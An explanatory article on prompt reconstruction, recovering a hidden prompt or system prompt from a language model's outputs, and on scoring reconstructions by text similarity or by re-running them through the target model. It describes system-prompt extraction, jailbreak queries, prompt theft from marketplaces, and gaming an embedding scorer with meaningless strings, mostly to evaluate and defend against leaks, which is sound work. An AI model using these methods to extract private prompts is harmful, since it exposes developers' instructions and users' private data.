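# Evaluating reconstructed prompts by re-running them through the original model

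## What a reconstructed prompt is and what can be tested about it

A large language model is a program that takes some text, called the prompt, and continues it with more text, called the response. Prompt reconstruction means trying to work out an unknown prompt from its response. Researchers also call this task prompt recovery, prompt inversion or language model inversion. The original prompt is the hidden text that went into the model, the reconstructed prompt is the guess at it, and the target model is the model that produced the response.

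An evaluator can check a reconstructed prompt in two ways. If they have the original prompt, they can compute its text similarity to the reconstruction. They can also run a closed-loop test, which means giving the reconstructed prompt to the target model and checking whether the regenerated responses resemble the responses to the original prompt. The two checks can disagree, and they support different conclusions.

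### From prompt to response

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In the form that *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. This process, called sampling, is the main reason the same prompt can produce different responses. The temperature, $T$, is a setting that controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. If there are only two possible tokens and one scores 1 higher than the other, it has a 73% chance of being picked at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at temperature 0.5. At temperature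 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

A log-probability is the logarithm of one of these probabilities. The log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response add up to the log-probability of the whole response, which measures how well a given prompt accounts for it. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text. Texts with related meanings get similar lists, so evaluators use embeddings to compare texts that share few words.

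Many applications put a hidden text, called the system prompt, before whatever the user types. It contains the developer's instructions, which according to *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) define the model's role, safety policies, output format and limits on tool use. A reconstruction can target either the system prompt or the user's own prompt. Re-running a reconstructed system prompt also requires user queries, because a system prompt works only in combination with them.

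### Who reconstructs prompts

Most of the literature considers an attacker who wants text that someone else has reason to hide. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, describe one attacker who wants the prompts behind responses that other people have published, and another who uses an application directly and wants its system prompt. The hidden prompt may contain private information. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Prompt Inversion*, give the example of a clinic that feeds patients' health information to a model and sends the resulting documents to insurers, who see the documents but not the prompts. The prompt may also be worth money, since people sell good prompts on marketplaces such as PromptBase.

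Defenders run the same reconstructions against their own systems to find out how much leaks. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested defences against their own attack in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2.0 lowered the attack's BLEU score (a measure of shared word sequences, here out of 100) only from 35 to 30. Adding random noise to the model's first layer worked better, but it also lowered the BLEU score of the model's ordinary responses by about 8% at a setting that balanced protection with response quality.

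Investigators also reconstruct prompts, to find out what produced a text. *Uncovering Hidden Intentions* (Give, Zaoral and Bruno, 2024) uses the example of an article arguing that France is the worst country in the world. If the prompt asked for exactly that article, the slant came from the person, not the model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) tries to recover the system prompt a model was given when it generated a training dataset, because a model trained on such data can acquire traits that people wouldn't notice by reading the data.

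### How the guess is made

The methods differ mainly in the information they require. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used the target model's full list of probabilities for the next token after the prompt. That list contains traces of the whole prompt. When they replaced one word in the first sentence of a Wikipedia passage with a synonym, the low-probability entries still differed many tokens later. They trained a second model on pairs of probability lists and prompts, and it recovered 27% of prompts exactly from Llama-2 7B. Many services do not reveal these probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues estimated that extracting a single prompt this way takes hundreds of thousands of queries.

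Zhang and colleagues' method, output2prompt, does not use the probabilities. A model trained on 30,000 prompts infers the hidden prompt from 64 text responses to it. The method recovered 21% of prompts exactly from the chat version of Llama-2 7B, and using 256 responses instead of 64 barely improved the results.

Reverse Prompt Engineering (RPE) needs five responses and no training. In *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, Li and Klabjan (2024) give a general-purpose model (GPT-3.5 in their experiments) the five responses and ask it for candidate prompts. They run each candidate, compare its output with the original responses, and have the model revise the candidates over several rounds. This takes 230 queries for each prompt.

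Inv2A, the method of Ye, Hu and colleagues, needs the target model's weights. It trains an encoder that turns a response into vectors in the target model's internal space. The target model, which is left unchanged, then decodes those vectors into a prompt. Across eight datasets of user prompts, Inv2A recovered 10% of the prompts exactly, and output2prompt recovered 4%.

Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, need only one response to reconstruct a prompt. They have the target model generate text, reverse the order of the tokens, and train a new model from scratch on the reversed text, so that it learns to predict the preceding token. Given a response, the new model writes the prompt from the last token to the first. After further training on 400 real prompts, it got an "exact" score of 65 out of 100 on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and 17 on Llama-2 7B. The 65 is probably not the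 percentage of prompts recovered in full, because then the average token overlap would be at least 65, and it was 64.

None of these figures ranks the methods across papers, because the target models and the prompts differ.

### Why a response does not settle its prompt

Different prompts can lead to the same response. Ye, Zhu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "50", where the user may have asked how many states the USA has or what 100 minus 50 is. Very short responses contain too little information to identify the prompt. Give and colleagues removed classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage from their data before they started, because they saw no point in looking for the prompt behind a bare "Yes". This left about 9,000 of some 15,000 prompts. Longer responses narrow the possibilities, but rarely to one wording. For example, a handful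 of responses would not be enough to tell whether the user had written "List three risks" or "Name three risks".

One prompt also leads to many responses. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-2 the same multiple-choice question about nonrenewable resources three times, and it chose coal every time but explained the choice in different words. Lowering the temperature to 0 reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examines the variation that remains at temperature 0. According to *GYROval* (2026), the lab got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs of a large model at that temperature, and 1,000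 identical ones once it used software whose arithmetic does not depend on how the server groups requests. So even the original prompt, run again, will usually not reproduce its earlier response. The noise floor of a closed-loop test is the amount by which the original prompt's responses differ from one another.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in a standard transformer, the design behind current language models, two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last token. The model itself therefore keeps the information that distinguishes one prompt from another. The paper's algorithm, SipIt, recovers the exact prompt from the internal states at all positions, by trying vocabulary tokens one position at a time until the state matches. The ambiguity arises later, when sampling reduces a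 distribution over the vocabulary to a single token.

With enough responses, the distribution comes back into view. Hu and colleagues make this precise for system prompts. Let $s^*$ be the original system prompt, $s$ a guess and $x$ a user query, and let $L(s)$ be the average negative log-probability that the model, under the guess, gives to responses it produced under the original. Then

$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

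The first term is the entropy of the responses to the original prompt, which the guess does not affect. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. An extension of Nikolaou and colleagues' result implies that different prompts almost surely give different distributions, so the original prompt fits better than any other.

That applies to the average over unlimited responses sampled from the full distribution. It holds much more loosely in practice. Hu and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to love a particular animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and searched for system prompts that fitted datasets of 10,000 such responses. The original prompts had an average loss of 0.410, and an empty prompt had 0.523. One standard search method found unreadable strings with a loss of 0.461, more than halfway from the empty prompt to the original.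 Yet under those strings the model named the animal as its favourite only 7% of the time, against 98% under the original prompts. The strings accounted fairly well for the number sequences but for almost nothing else, so anyone claiming that two prompts produce the same behaviour has to specify on which queries.

Suhail and colleagues build the ambiguity into their definition of the task. For an observed response $y$ they accept any prompt in the set

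$$\mathcal{X}_y = \{x : S(P_f(\cdot \mid x), y) \le \varepsilon\}$$

where $P_f(\cdot \mid x)$ is the distribution of the target model's responses to $x$, $S$ compares that distribution with $y$, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. (They call $S$ a similarity measure, but with the inequality this way round it has to be a distance.) The original prompt has no special standing here. If $y$ was an unusual draw, the original may even fall outside the set.

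### Same words, same request, same behaviour

As a running example, suppose the observed response names roof leaks, inverter failure and slow payback, with a sentence on each, and three people have guessed what the prompt was.

- Original: "List three risks of home solar panels in one sentence each."
- Candidate A: "What are the downsides of home solar panels?"
- Candidate B: "List three benefits of home solar panels in one sentence each."
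- Candidate C: "Write that roof leaks, inverter failure and slow payback are risks of home solar panels, one sentence each."

Which reconstruction is best depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. B is clearly best if the claim is that the reconstruction has the same words as the original, since ten of the eleven words are in place, but its meaning is the opposite. A comes closest if the claim is that the two prompts make the same request (semantic equivalence), though it omits the number of items and the length limit. If the claim is that the target model behaves the same way under both prompts (functional equivalence), the evidence is response consistency, meaning how closely the regenerated responses match the responses to the original. C may well score highest on that measure because it contains the answer: it includes the risks that the original left the model to choose. Such material,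 which comes from the response and was never in the original prompt, is called carried-over content.

Identical wording would establish all three claims. Without it, evidence for one claim is only weak evidence for the others. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, separate fidelity, the similarity of the prompts, from functionality, the similarity of the responses to normal queries. Their fidelity covers both wording and request, but their example shows that a prompt can closely match the wording of the original while requesting the opposite. The target text tells an AI agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. A version that tells the agent to refuse to do each of these things scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same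 order, gaps allowed. A version with the right meaning in different words and format scores 27.

Published claims sometimes go beyond their evidence. Li and Klabjan describe RPE's prompts as more functionally aligned with the originals than output2prompt's, but they base this comparison on similarities between embeddings of the prompts. They re-run candidate prompts to rank them during the search, but not in this evaluation.

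Whether a reconstruction breaches privacy depends on its words, and usually on only a few of them. Ye, Zhu and colleagues say that an attacker on text prompts does not care whether the reconstruction yields the same response, only whether it recovers the sensitive content. A reconstruction with the patient's name and diagnosis is a breach even if everything else in it is wrong. A score averaged over the whole prompt can hide such a breach, which is a reason to count the sensitive items separately. *PANOPTICON* (2026), a dataset for studying privacy leaks, includes a trial attack evaluated partly by the share of named entities recovered. Where the secret is the instructions themselves, what they ask for matters as well as their wording. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* defines leakage to include both verbatim and semantically equivalent reconstructions.

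Someone copying a paid application needs to reproduce its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues call exact extraction "an overkill" for this purpose, since many differently worded prompts produce much the same output. But the copy must behave like the original on the queries its future users will send, not just on those the attacker collected.

Tracing a text's origin can mean finding out whether a model wrote it or what the user asked for. For the first purpose, the reconstructed prompt needs to match the original in behaviour. *IPAD* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) guesses a prompt for the text, has a model answer it, and uses a trained classifier to compare the new text with the old. With ChatGPT regenerating the texts, this method correctly classified 99.4% of student-style essays by a different model, Llama-3-70B, and 99.7% of those by humans. A match can therefore show that a machine wrote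 the text without showing which machine. For the second purpose, the reconstructed prompt needs to match the user's request, and a match in behaviour can mislead. Candidate C would regenerate the solar panel text very well, but it would mislead an investigator into believing that the user had picked the three risks.

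## Comparing the reconstructed text with the original prompt

Most of the recovery rates in the previous section are text similarities. Evaluators can compute these without access to the target model and get the same number every time. Deciding what to count is difficult. Evaluators use at least six measures, and the choice of measure can change how methods rank, even with the same prompts.

### The measures

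Exact match is 1 if the two prompts are identical and 0 otherwise. Averaged over a test set, it gives the percentage of prompts recovered in full. A reconstruction that differs only by a comma or a capital letter scores 0, the same as one about the wrong subject, unless the evaluator first removes punctuation and converts both prompts to lowercase.

Token F1 gives partial credit. Let $m$ be the number of tokens the two prompts share, $c$ the number in the reconstructed prompt and $r$ the number in the original. Precision is $m/c$, recall is $m/r$, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

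$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{c + r}$$

Word order makes no difference to it, and "the" counts as much as "not".

In the running example, the original prompt ("List three risks of home solar panels in one sentence each") has 11 words. Candidate A ("What are the downsides of home solar panels?") has 8 and shares 4 of them, so its word-level F1 is 8/19, or 0.42. Candidate B, which has "benefits" in place of "risks", shares 10 of its 11 words and gets 20/22, or 0.91. Candidate C, which contains the answer, shares 8 of its 18 words and gets 16/29, or 0.55. Candidate B scores highest by a wide margin even though it reverses the meaning, and Candidate A scores lowest even though its request is closest to the original.

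BLEU comes from machine translation. It looks at sequences of words as well as single words:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{1 - r/c}\right) \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the reconstruction that also occur in the original. The first factor lowers the score of a reconstruction that is shorter than the original. Synonyms don't count as matches. Without smoothing, a reconstruction that shares no four-word sequence with the original scores zero, which happens often when prompts are short.

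ROUGE is a family of scores for evaluating summaries. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and its F1 version is the same as word-level F1. ROUGE-L replaces $m$ with the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, so it accounts for word order, but synonyms still don't count as matches.

| Measure | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
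| Word-level F1 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| BLEU (0 to 100) | 24 | 74 | 27 |

ROUGE-L and F1 agree here because the shared words happen to come in the same order in all three candidates.

The other two measures compare embeddings. Cosine similarity takes one vector for each prompt, $u$ and $v$, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

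It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Published tables often multiply it by 100. BERTScore uses a separate vector for every token, computed in context. For each token $x_i$ of the original it finds the most similar token $\hat{x}_j$ of the reconstruction and averages these best matches to get recall:

$$R = \frac{1}{r} \sum_{i=1}^{r} \max_j \cos(x_i, \hat{x}_j)$$

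Precision is the same calculation in the other direction, and BERTScore F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Both measures depend on the model that produces the vectors, and both handle opposites poorly. "Risks" and "benefits" appear in similar sentences, and models tend to learn similar vectors for such words, so an evaluator can't count on either measure to give Candidate B a low score.

Nothing in these definitions is specific to prompts. Suhail and colleagues, for instance, apply token-based measures to regenerated responses as well.

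### How the choice changes the ranking

The 2024 evaluation of output2prompt is a clear example of measures giving conflicting results, though it is now old and its target model is older. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with four others on prompts to the chat version of Llama-2 7B. One was the probability-based method of Morris and colleagues, here called logit2text. "Few-shot" means showing a language model two worked examples and asking it to guess the prompt. The jailbreak methods use 27 adversarial queries to try to get the target model to reveal its prompt. One row gives the result for the average query and the other for the best.

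| Method | Cosine | BLEU | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| output2prompt | 96.7 | 56.8 | 21.1 | 79.5 |
| logit2text | 93.5 | 53.4 | 26.6 | 75.7 |
| Few-shot | 94.1 | 25.9 | 4.0 | 61.2 |
| Jailbreak, best query | 92.9 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 60.1 |
| Jailbreak, average | 85.8 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |

On cosine similarity output2prompt leads logit2text by 3.2 points, and on exact match it trails by 5.5. Neither gap looks like noise, since the standard errors are at most 0.2 for the two cosines and 1.4 for the two exact-match rates. A little arithmetic explains the disagreement. Prompts recovered exactly have a token F1 of 100, so the remaining ones must average about 67 for logit2text and 74 for output2prompt. The older method gets more prompts perfectly right, and when it misses, it misses by more. Someone after a secret string might well prefer it. Zhang and colleagues have an attacker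 in mind who wants to copy an application, and they focus on cosine similarity for that reason. (They also had GPT-4o judge whether the two prompts would produce similar outputs.)

The few-shot row is odder because its cosine similarity is slightly higher than logit2text's, even though it has less than half the BLEU score and a sixth of the exact matches.

The average jailbreak query recovers no prompt exactly and has a BLEU score of 11.1, yet its cosine similarity is 85.8, which would probably look like a good result on its own. In this experiment, nearly all the useful differences in cosine similarity fall between 85 and 100. Rescaling the scores so that 85.8 becomes 0 and 100 stays the same gives output2prompt 77 and logit2text 54, which shows the difference between them far more clearly than the original 96.7 and 93.5. The same compression appears when Zhang and colleagues lower the target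 model's sampling temperature from 1.5 to 1, with BLEU falling by 12 points and cosine similarity by only 2.

A good zero point for cosine similarity is the average score when each reconstruction is paired with the original prompt of a different test item. This measures how similar unrelated prompts are and requires no further queries. A failed attack is a less suitable zero point because its output still shares some words with the prompt.

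### Dependence on the embedding model

A cosine similarity also means little without the name of the embedding model. Li and Klabjan used two OpenAI embedding models to compare the same original prompts with the same reconstructions, which RPE had recovered from GPT-3.5. On their main test set, the average similarity was 90.1% under text-embedding-ada-002 and 71.2% under text-embedding-3-large.

The second embedding model lowers the scores and also widens the differences between them. On a harder set of 100 role-playing prompts, many with restrictions such as "do not write explanations", RPE's score dropped by 4.8% under the first model and 11.9% under the second. Its lead over the version of output2prompt built for system prompts was 2.3% under the first and 8.1% under the second. The size of RPE's advantage therefore depends heavily on the embedding model, and these results don't show which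 model is right. Li and Klabjan also report an average improvement of 8.55% across all their datasets and both embedding models, but this figure is hard to interpret because it mixes two scales on which a point means different things.

Scores from different papers are not comparable even when the papers use the same embedding model. Zhang and colleagues also used text-embedding-ada-002, and output2prompt scored 96.7 on their prompts. On Li and Klabjan's prompts, output2prompt scored below RPE, whose best score with that embedding model was 90.1.

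### The Kaggle contest

What happens when people optimise directly for an embedding score became clear in spring 2024, when Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, ran one called LLM Prompt Recovery. The organisers had Gemma, a small open model from Google, rewrite about 1,300 texts. Contestants' programs received each text before and after and had to guess the instruction, for example "Convert this into a sea shanty". *Business Understanding*, a page of one participant's working notes, gives the scoring rule. The organisers embedded the guess $\hat{p}$ and the true instruction $p$ with a model called sentence-t5-base and cubed the cosine:

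$$\text{score} = \cos\big(e(\hat{p}), e(p)\big)^3$$

The organisers cubed the similarity scores because embedding similarity tends to be high even for wrong answers. Cubing lowers 0.99 to 0.97 and 0.85 to 0.61. The final score was the average over all items.

One participant submitted the sentence "Improve the text to this." for every item and scored 0.60. The same participant's *Solution Summary* reports 0.63 for a longer sentence of the same kind, which begins "Please improve this text". The best entries did not score much higher. CLIST's *Standings LLM Prompt Recovery* (2024) lists second place at 0.71, and *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition* puts its own score of 0.657 at 0.059 below the top, which makes the winning score about 0.716. Most scores were close together. In the CLIST standings, rank 468 has 0.63 and rank 1,332 has 0.61, so more than 800 places fall within 0.02, which is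 also the uncertainty that the participant estimated for a single leaderboard score in *Iteration 7. Pause and analysis* (2024).

The fixed sentence beat many serious attempts, including guesses from Mixtral, then a strong open model. A table in Yüksel's *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces* shows how. The true instruction is "Convert this text into a sea shanty." The guess "Transform this text into a sea shanty" scores 0.97, and the original without the word "sea" scores 0.90. "Convert this text into a song" scores 0.64, "Make this text better" 0.62, and "Convert this text into song lyrics" 0.61. In these examples, a guesser who recognises that the output is a song scores only 0.02 higher than one who guesses without looking at it, or 0.01 lower, depending on the wording.

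Several participants raised their scores by joining guesses together. In *Solution Summary*, joining four guesses from one model raised the score from 0.62 to 0.64, and adding the 0.63 sentence to the final set of models' guesses raised it from 0.64 to 0.66. *LLM Prompt Recovery 银牌方案总结(1)* (Roschild.Rui, 2024), a silver-medal write-up, reports a gain of about 0.01 from removing the full stops at the end of guesses before joining them.

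*LLM_Prompt_Recovery* (早野, 2024) reports that the winner found a meaningless string, mostly repetitions of the fragment "lucrarea", that added up to 0.05 to a score when appended to a guess. In *Prompt Recovery Challenge*, another team describes submitting the same meaningless string for every item instead of guessing each prompt. The team generated a large pool of plausible instructions and used a genetic algorithm to find the string with the highest average similarity to the pool. It came 13th of 2,175 teams.

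### Why averaging invites this

The sentence-t5-base model represents a text as a single vector by averaging the vectors of its tokens, a step called mean pooling. Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of this vector, and every token added to the text contributes to that direction. Ten tokens appended to a ten-token guess make up half of the average.

A simplified model shows how a generic guess can outscore a specific but wrong one. Suppose that every prompt's embedding has length 1 and is the sum of two parts: a vector $c$ that all prompts share, and a vector $d$ of its own, at right angles to $c$ and to every other prompt's $d$. Let $s = \lVert c \rVert^2$. A specific but wrong guess shares only $c$ with the true prompt, so its cosine is $s$. A generic guess consisting of $c$ alone has a cosine of $\sqrt{s}$, which is higher because $s$ is less than 1. With $s = 0.72$, cubing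 these cosines gives scores of 0.37 for the wrong guess and 0.61 for the generic one. In the contest, submitting the unrewritten text as the guess scored 0.38, and "Improve the text to this." scored 0.60. These results are close to the model's, but two numbers are weak support for such a crude model.

Joining guesses works for the same reason. If the embedding of a joined text is roughly the average of the embeddings of its parts, then $n$ different wrong guesses have a cosine of

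$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s + (1 - s)/n}}$$

This rises from $s$ towards $\sqrt{s}$ as $n$ grows, because the wrong parts point in different directions and partly cancel. 早野 offers much the same explanation as a conjecture, and adds that it is not exact because each token's vector depends on its neighbours, so joining two texts changes the vectors in both. If a contestant pads a guess with an empty phrase, with $s = 0.72$ and equal weights, the score after cubing falls from 1 to 0.91 for a correct guess and rises from 0.37 to 0.53 for a wrong one. Padding therefore raises the average score of anyone who is right less than about 63% of the time.

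The filler only needs an embedding that points along $c$, so it doesn't have to be English. Yüksel's search goes through ten positions in turn, tries every token in the vocabulary at each, keeps the one that most raises the average similarity to a pool of prompts, and then makes a second pass. The result is gibberish, but on average it outscores every natural-language prompt. According to 早野, repeating the model's end-of-text marker also raises similarities, but the contest's version of the software did not treat typed text as that marker, so the winner searched for ordinary strings with nearly the same embedding.

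Yüksel suggests combining the score with a classifier that rejects anything other than valid English. That would have rejected the gibberish but still allowed "Improve the text to this." Yüksel also doubts that better embedding models would remove the weakness, because any embedding space has a middle. A more direct safeguard is to report the score of the best constant guess and judge every method by how far it exceeds that score. If the organisers had set 0.63 as zero, a score of 0.64 would not have looked like a successful reconstruction.

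*Solution Summary* makes the deeper criticism that similarity to one prompt is a poor test, because different prompts can produce the same rewritten text. The participant would have preferred to measure how probable the rewritten text is under the guessed prompt, which takes more computation because it requires running the model. *Iteration 7* describes a practical obstacle to doing so in this case. The organisers had probably edited Gemma's outputs, and an edited text is no longer quite what any prompt would produce.

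### Pass marks

Average scores are hard to act on, so some evaluations count a reconstruction as a success if it reaches a threshold. *NOIR* (Nguyen, Ton and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that writes code. The user's computer runs the first and last layers of the model and a cloud provider runs the middle, so the provider receives vectors instead of the prompt and may try to reconstruct the prompt from them. An attack succeeds on a prompt if its best attempt reaches a BLEU score of 20 or a ROUGE score of 0.4, both computed on single words. Nguyen and colleagues hold that the gist is clear above these thresholds, which they took from Google Cloud's documentation and a web page by the company klu.ai, respectively. They argue that a stricter privacy test would raise false alarms over reconstructions that nobody could exploit, and that real users can ignore the thresholds and look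 at the reconstructed prompts themselves.

All three solar panel candidates pass the ROUGE-1 threshold of 0.4. Candidate A scores lowest, at 0.42, and Candidate B, which asks for benefits, scores 0.91. Counting single words also makes the BLEU threshold easier to reach than the usual four-word version does. It raises Candidate A's score from 24 to 34, so a threshold set for one version of a measure does not carry over to another.

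Nguyen and colleagues' results without any defence show that a success rate can hide how much of each prompt leaked. They used two collections of Python programming tasks, MBPP and BigCodeBench. The attack succeeded on 54% of the MBPP test set when the prompts included test cases, and on 32% of BigCodeBench. But BigCodeBench leaked more by the other three measures, with an average BLEU of 16.7 against 11.5, an average ROUGE of 0.47 against 0.39, and 28% of the prompts' tokens recovered against 10%. The likely reason is the spread of the scores. The 68% of BigCodeBench prompts that failed all scored below 0.4 on ROUGE, so the rest must have averaged about 0.6 or more to bring the mean up to 0.47. Those prompts leaked badly, but the success rate gives them the same weight as an MBPP prompt that scored 0.41.

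The provider in this study also tries to reconstruct the code that the model writes, so the researchers could use a functional test alongside the text thresholds. On MBPP, 99% of the reconstructed programs reached the BLEU or ROUGE threshold, but only 46% passed at least one of the unit tests that the original program passed. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a single wrong token can break a program while barely changing its BLEU score.

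An evaluator who needs a threshold can avoid most of the problems with using one by publishing either the full distribution of scores or the success rate at several thresholds, along with the success rate of guessing the same text every time.

### When the words themselves matter

Text similarity is the right kind of test when the claim is about the text: that a name, a password or a particular instruction got out. Re-running the prompt adds little there, since a model may write the same letter whichever patient's name is in it. Even then, an average over the whole prompt can hide a breach, as an invented example shows:

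- Original: "Write a letter to the insurer of Maria Keller about her epilepsy treatment."
- First reconstruction: "Write a letter to the insurer of a patient about her medical treatment."
- Second reconstruction: "Maria Keller has epilepsy."

The first reconstruction has a word-level F1 of 0.77 but discloses no private information, while the second has an F1 of 0.35 and discloses all of it. Under the thresholds in *NOIR*, the first counts as a successful attack and the second as a failed one, even though only the second is harmful.

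Checking for each sensitive item separately avoids this, provided the evaluator lists the items before the attack. Passwords, keys and account numbers need an exact match, because a string with one wrong character does not work even though its embedding is nearly the same. Names and dates need some allowance for format, so that "4 March" matches "March 4". Nguyen and colleagues include a measure of this type for code, which records whether package, variable and function names from the original appear in the reconstruction. The score was 0.98 without a defence and 0.038 with theirs.

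Instructions should be compared rule by rule. If the original is a system prompt with twelve rules, the evaluation should count how many of them appear in the reconstruction with their negations and numbers intact. "Never offer refunds above 50 dollars" and "Offer refunds above 50 dollars" have opposite meanings but differ by one word, so any overlap score will treat them as nearly the same rule. Requiring an exact match for each rule avoids this error but misses accurate paraphrases. Where an attacker could use a paraphrase, someone has to read each original rule alongside its reconstruction.

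A comparison should not count items that an attacker could have supplied without seeing the hidden prompt. In one test, Nguyen and colleagues had the provider match the most frequent vectors to the most frequent words in public data. The provider recovered "Write", "a", "Python", "function", "to" and a formatting marker, all of which came from a template that every prompt shared. The success rate was zero when the template was excluded.

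## Running the reconstructed prompt and scoring its responses

A closed-loop test measures how the target model responds to the reconstructed prompt, which can't be determined by comparing the text of the two prompts. A similarity score means little by itself, because two responses to the original prompt also differ from each other. Most of the work goes into measuring that difference and keeping everything except the prompt the same.

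The closed-loop test goes from response to prompt and back to response. It is easy to confuse with a round trip from prompt to response and back to prompt, which Ye and colleagues measured while developing Inv2A. They had GPT-2, a small, old model, respond to 2,000 prompts from a public instruction dataset, then fed the responses back into GPT-2 to see whether it would return the prompts. They compared the results with the original prompts using BLEU, a measure of text similarity, and the score was only 4.75.

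### The procedure

An evaluator who has the original prompt and can still run it would proceed as follows.

1. Fix the exact version of the target model, its decoding settings (the temperature, the maximum length and any rule that excludes unlikely tokens) and everything else the model receives, such as a system prompt, earlier messages or search results.
2. If the hidden text is a system prompt or a template, choose user inputs to run it with. They should be new, because a reconstruction may work only on the inputs it came from.
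3. Sample several new responses to the original prompt and the same number to the reconstructed prompt. Alternate between the two, so that any change in the service affects both.
4. Compare every regenerated response with every original one and average the scores.
5. Compare the original responses with one another in the same way. This gives the noise floor, which serves to correct the average from step 4.
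6. Score a few control prompts too, and report the raw averages as well as the corrected ones, with confidence intervals.

Step 4 should exclude the observed response. The reconstruction was based on that response, so it may reproduce that response's details better than those of other responses to the original prompt.

Step 4 needs a similarity measure, which determines what counts as the same behaviour. The evaluator can use embeddings for prose and unit tests for code. If the responses are only yes or no, the evaluator can compare how often each prompt gets a yes.

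Ten responses to each prompt make 100 pairs, but a single odd response affects ten of them, so a standard error that treats the pairs as 100 independent measurements will be too small. The evaluator can avoid this by using a bootstrap to compute confidence intervals. Each round redraws whole responses at random with replacement and recomputes the score, leaving out pairs in which a response is matched with its own copy. Repeating this about a thousand times shows how much the score varies. For an average over many test prompts, the evaluator should redraw the test prompts as well. Using more test prompts makes a reconstruction method's average score more precise, but judging one particular reconstruction requires more responses to that prompt.

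### Correcting for the noise floor

Suppose an evaluator runs three prompts ten times each. They are the solar panel prompt ("List three risks of home solar panels in one sentence each"), Candidate A, which asks for the downsides of home solar panels, and Candidate B, which asks for three benefits. The scores here are invented. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original responses have an average similarity of 0.40 to one another. Candidate A's responses average 0.28 in similarity to the original ones, and Candidate B's average 0.14.

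Candidate A's score of 0.28 should be compared with the 0.40 that the original prompt scores against itself. That score is well below 1 because the model picks different risks and different words each time. A reconstruction that behaved exactly like the original would also score about 0.40, so each candidate's score is divided by 0.40. Candidate A gets 0.28/0.40, or 0.70, and Candidate B gets 0.14/0.40, or 0.35. Word-level F1 ranked them in the opposite order, with 0.91 for Candidate B and 0.42 for Candidate A.

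### PRSA's normalised score

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PRSA*, use the same ratio to evaluate a method for stealing prompts that people sell on marketplaces. These prompts are usually templates with a slot for the buyer's input, such as the name of a product to advertise. The evaluator puts the same inputs into the original and the reconstructed template and computes

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{C_i}{N_i}, \qquad C_i = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j,k} M(\hat{y}_{ij}, y_{ik}), \qquad N_i = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j<k} M(y_{ij}, y_{ik})$$

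Here $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the number of responses to each. The $j$-th response on input $i$ is $y_{ij}$ for the original prompt and $\hat{y}_{ij}$ for the reconstructed one, and $M$ is a similarity measure. The numerator, $C_i$, averages $M$ over all $m^2$ pairs with one response from each prompt. The denominator, $N_i$, is the noise floor for that input, which averages $M$ over the $m(m-1)/2$ pairs of original responses.

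Yang and colleagues report the score for three choices of $M$. They use BLEU for what they call semantic similarity, FastKASSIM (a comparison of parse trees) for syntax, and the reciprocal of the Jensen–Shannon divergence for structure. The label "semantic" is misleading, because two responses that list the same three risks in different words can have a BLEU score close to zero. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) compared sets of responses using BLEU and ROUGE and found both metrics very sensitive to small changes and less reliable than embeddings. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. As the distributions become more alike, the divergence approaches zero and its reciprocal grows without limit, so one nearly identical pair can dominate an average.

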